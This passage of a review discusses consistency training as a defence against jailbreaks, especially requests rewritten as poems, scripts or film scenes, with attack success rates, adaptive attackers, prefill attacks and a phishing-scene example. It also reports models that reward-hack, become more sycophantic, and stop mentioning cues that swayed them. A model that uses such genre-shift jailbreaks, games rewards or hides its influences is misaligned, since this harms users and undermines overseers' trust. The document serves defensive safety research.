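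ACT and BCT affected the style of Gemini's refusals differently. In one example, the ACT model stayed in character as the boastful expert but gave no usable instructions, while the BCT model dropped the role and refused. A writer might prefer the first reply because it keeps the fiction going.

### Reasoning models and adaptive attacks

The ranking changed in a later study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained five such models on about 100 pairs each, mostly plain HarmBench requests and PAIR's rewrites of them. Both methods worked well against fixed jailbreaks. The team then trained an attacker against each defended model with reinforcement learning. This attacker succeeded almost every time on the undefended models and almost never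 on three of the five ACT models. BCT was much less reliable, except on GPT-OSS 20B, where the two methods were about equal.

Shah and colleagues point out that BCT has to copy a long chain of reasoning, while ACT acts only where the reply begins. But their study differed from the earlier one in its models, data and use of harmless examples, so the reversal may have other causes. They measured the side effects of the jailbreak training with MMLU, where ACT lagged by a few points, but MMLU doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

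This study is especially relevant to literary forms because PAIR rewrites the whole request. The two prompts usually share only about six tokens, which close the user's message and open the reply, but matching activations on those tokens was enough. The team also found that adding a single direction made the undefended model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it made the ACT model comply again. ACT may therefore work by strengthening refusal at the start of the reply, where *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* found that the signal of harm had faded.

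*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* keeps the focus on outputs but drops BCT's fixed answers. The model in training writes its own answer to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt scores each token. The loss for a token is

log P(token | wrapped prompt) − log P₀(token | clean prompt)

where P₀ is the frozen copy's probability. Suppose the model opens with an agreeable word to which it gives a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives 0.01. The loss is 4.09, and training makes that opening less likely.

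An attacker trained on each defended model had an ASR of 0% on Qwen3 4B and 1% on Qwen3 8B with this method, compared with about 12% and 4% with BCT. The paper's abstract implies a higher average ASR for BCT than its main text does. BCT also reduced GPT-OSS 20B to single-digit accuracy on three tests of general ability.

One example in the paper is in effect a genre-shift jailbreak. The clean prompt asks for a phishing script, and the wrapped prompt asks for a film scene in which a scammer talks to a victim. Qwen3 8B wrote the scene after BCT but refused after on-policy training. A single example is weak evidence, and it isn't clear that refusing was right, since films often show scams. Consistency training assumes that the rewrite has the same aim as the plain request, but the loss doesn't test this assumption.

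### Other parts of the transformer and other threats

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more consistency training methods. One matches the activations inside the MLPs, and the other matches how each attention head distributes its attention over earlier tokens. The paper also tested whether training against one threat helps with others. The threats included frustration, in which the model gives distressed replies after a user keeps rejecting its answers, and prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

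The table shows transfer on Gemma 3 27B, and lower figures are better throughout. The sycophancy figures are relative to the untrained model, and frustration is scored from 0 to 10. The prefill column shows how much the attack increases compliance.

| Training | Sycophancy | ClearHarm ASR | Frustration | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, MLP matching | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
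| Jailbreaks, BCT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration, BCT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

On one of the five models, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) on jailbreaks helped with every threat except jailbreaks, where the attack success rate rose from 0.49 to 0.51. Results on the other four models were similar. Averaged over all five, the attack success rate on ClearHarm was 0.35 before BCT and 0.36 after.

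This seems to contradict the large reductions that Irpan and colleagues found. Too little data may be the reason, since filtering left only 65 to 175 training requests per model, but Shah and colleagues succeeded with about 100 pairs. The test may be a better explanation. All three of its sources are collections of plain harmful requests, and it is unclear from the description whether the team wrapped them in jailbreaks. If it did not, the results should change little, because BCT trains a model to treat wrapped prompts like plain ones and doesn't train it to treat plain ones differently.

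Attention matching did better on some models. It lowered the ClearHarm attack success rate from 0.49 to 0.24 on Gemma 3 27B, but raised it from 0.06 to 0.27 on Qwen3 4B. The ACT results are unusable because they appear in one table but, according to another, the team did not run ACT on jailbreaks.

The most striking case of backfiring is doubtful because Gautam and colleagues report it inconsistently. They conclude that BCT against frustration raised the jailbreak ASR from 0.49 to 0.87, perhaps because the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping. But their appendix gives the same two figures as refusal rates, which would make the change a large improvement. According to the appendix, the three methods that match internal states were the ones that backfired, lowering the refusal rate from 0.49 to between 0.34 and 0.39.

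A test that gave the model biographical facts about people such as Hitler and Genghis Khan, to see whether it would adopt their views, provides better evidence of backfiring. It shows that whether a defense helps or harms can depend on how the prompt is arranged. BCT against frustration raised the average alignment score from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after.

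### Copying a faulty answer

BCT and ACT both treat the model's reaction to the clean prompt as correct. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to have particular faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training to see what happens when that reaction is wrong.

ACT and BCT reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by 55.2 and 48.5 percentage points. But they raised sycophancy by 18.8 and 10.0 points. These models' answers to clean prompts were often already sycophantic, and training spread the sycophancy to the wrapped prompts. The increase was strongest in base models. In a comparison of Llama models, it almost disappeared in the instruction-tuned versions.

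Harmful compliance also rose after consistency training. The average score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, went from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. This is weak evidence about jailbreak defenses, because most of those runs used methods other than BCT and ACT, and none of the training aimed to strengthen refusals. It is still a good reason to retest a model on plain harmful requests after this kind of training.

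### Pairs of poems and prose

For literary forms, the clean prompt would be a harmful request in prose, and the wrapped prompt would be the same request written as a poem. BCT would train the model to give the poem the same refusal it gives the prose. ACT would match the activations at the few closing tokens that the two prompts share. Attention matching would be harder to apply because it relies on shared wording, and the poem rewords the request.

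The poetry studies by Bisconti and colleagues and by Sorokoletova and colleagues already contain suitable pairs. Qwen3-14B gave harmful answers to Sorokoletova and colleagues' poems much more often than to the prose versions. The difference implies that in at least 36% of those pairs, or about 440, the model answered the prose safely and the poem harmfully. That is more pairs than Shah and colleagues used, though some of the safe answers may not be refusals.

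A developer would have to remove the roughly 125 pairs in which the prose version got a harmful answer. Otherwise BCT would teach the model to give harmful answers to those poems as well. For the same reason, consistency training can't help with a request that the model doesn't refuse in any form.

Harmless poems need different treatment because the form can be part of the request. If a user asks for a ballad about a murder, training the model to copy its answer to a prose version could teach it to ignore the form. Irpan and colleagues warn more generally that models may learn to ignore too much. Shah and colleagues avoided this for harmless examples by pairing each prompt with itself, so that training preserved the model's original behavior. The same approach would work for harmless ballads and scripts.

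No published study appears to have tried consistency training on paired poems and prose, or to have trained on one literary form and tested on another. The nearest equivalent is a study of sycophancy, *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which trained two models to ignore one kind of misleading cue in multiple-choice questions and tested them on five other kinds. BCT reduced the influence of the unseen cues on Llama 3.1 8B, but on average it did not do so on GPT-OSS 20B. Both models also became less likely to mention a cue that had swayed them, which would make the problem harder to notice.

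Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often a behavior occurs. The model answers each prompt many times, and every answer earns

reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

T is 1 if the answer shows the unwanted behavior and 0 if it doesn't, p is the rate of that behavior on this prompt, and p_ref is the target rate. If a model gives harmful answers to a poem 40% of the time and to the prose version 5% of the time, each harmful answer to the poem gets a reward of −0.21 and each safe one gets 0.14. The wording and form of the answer don't affect the reward.

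Rate matching reduced the average influence of unseen cues on both models and largely preserved the models' tendency to mention those cues. It also doesn't need a clean prompt. A developer could write the same harmful request as a poem, a script and a diary entry, and train the model toward the lowest rate of harmful answers among the three. Imran and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work. The method would take a lot of compute, since they sampled 128 answers to every prompt, and it would need a judge that can recognize harm in each literary form.
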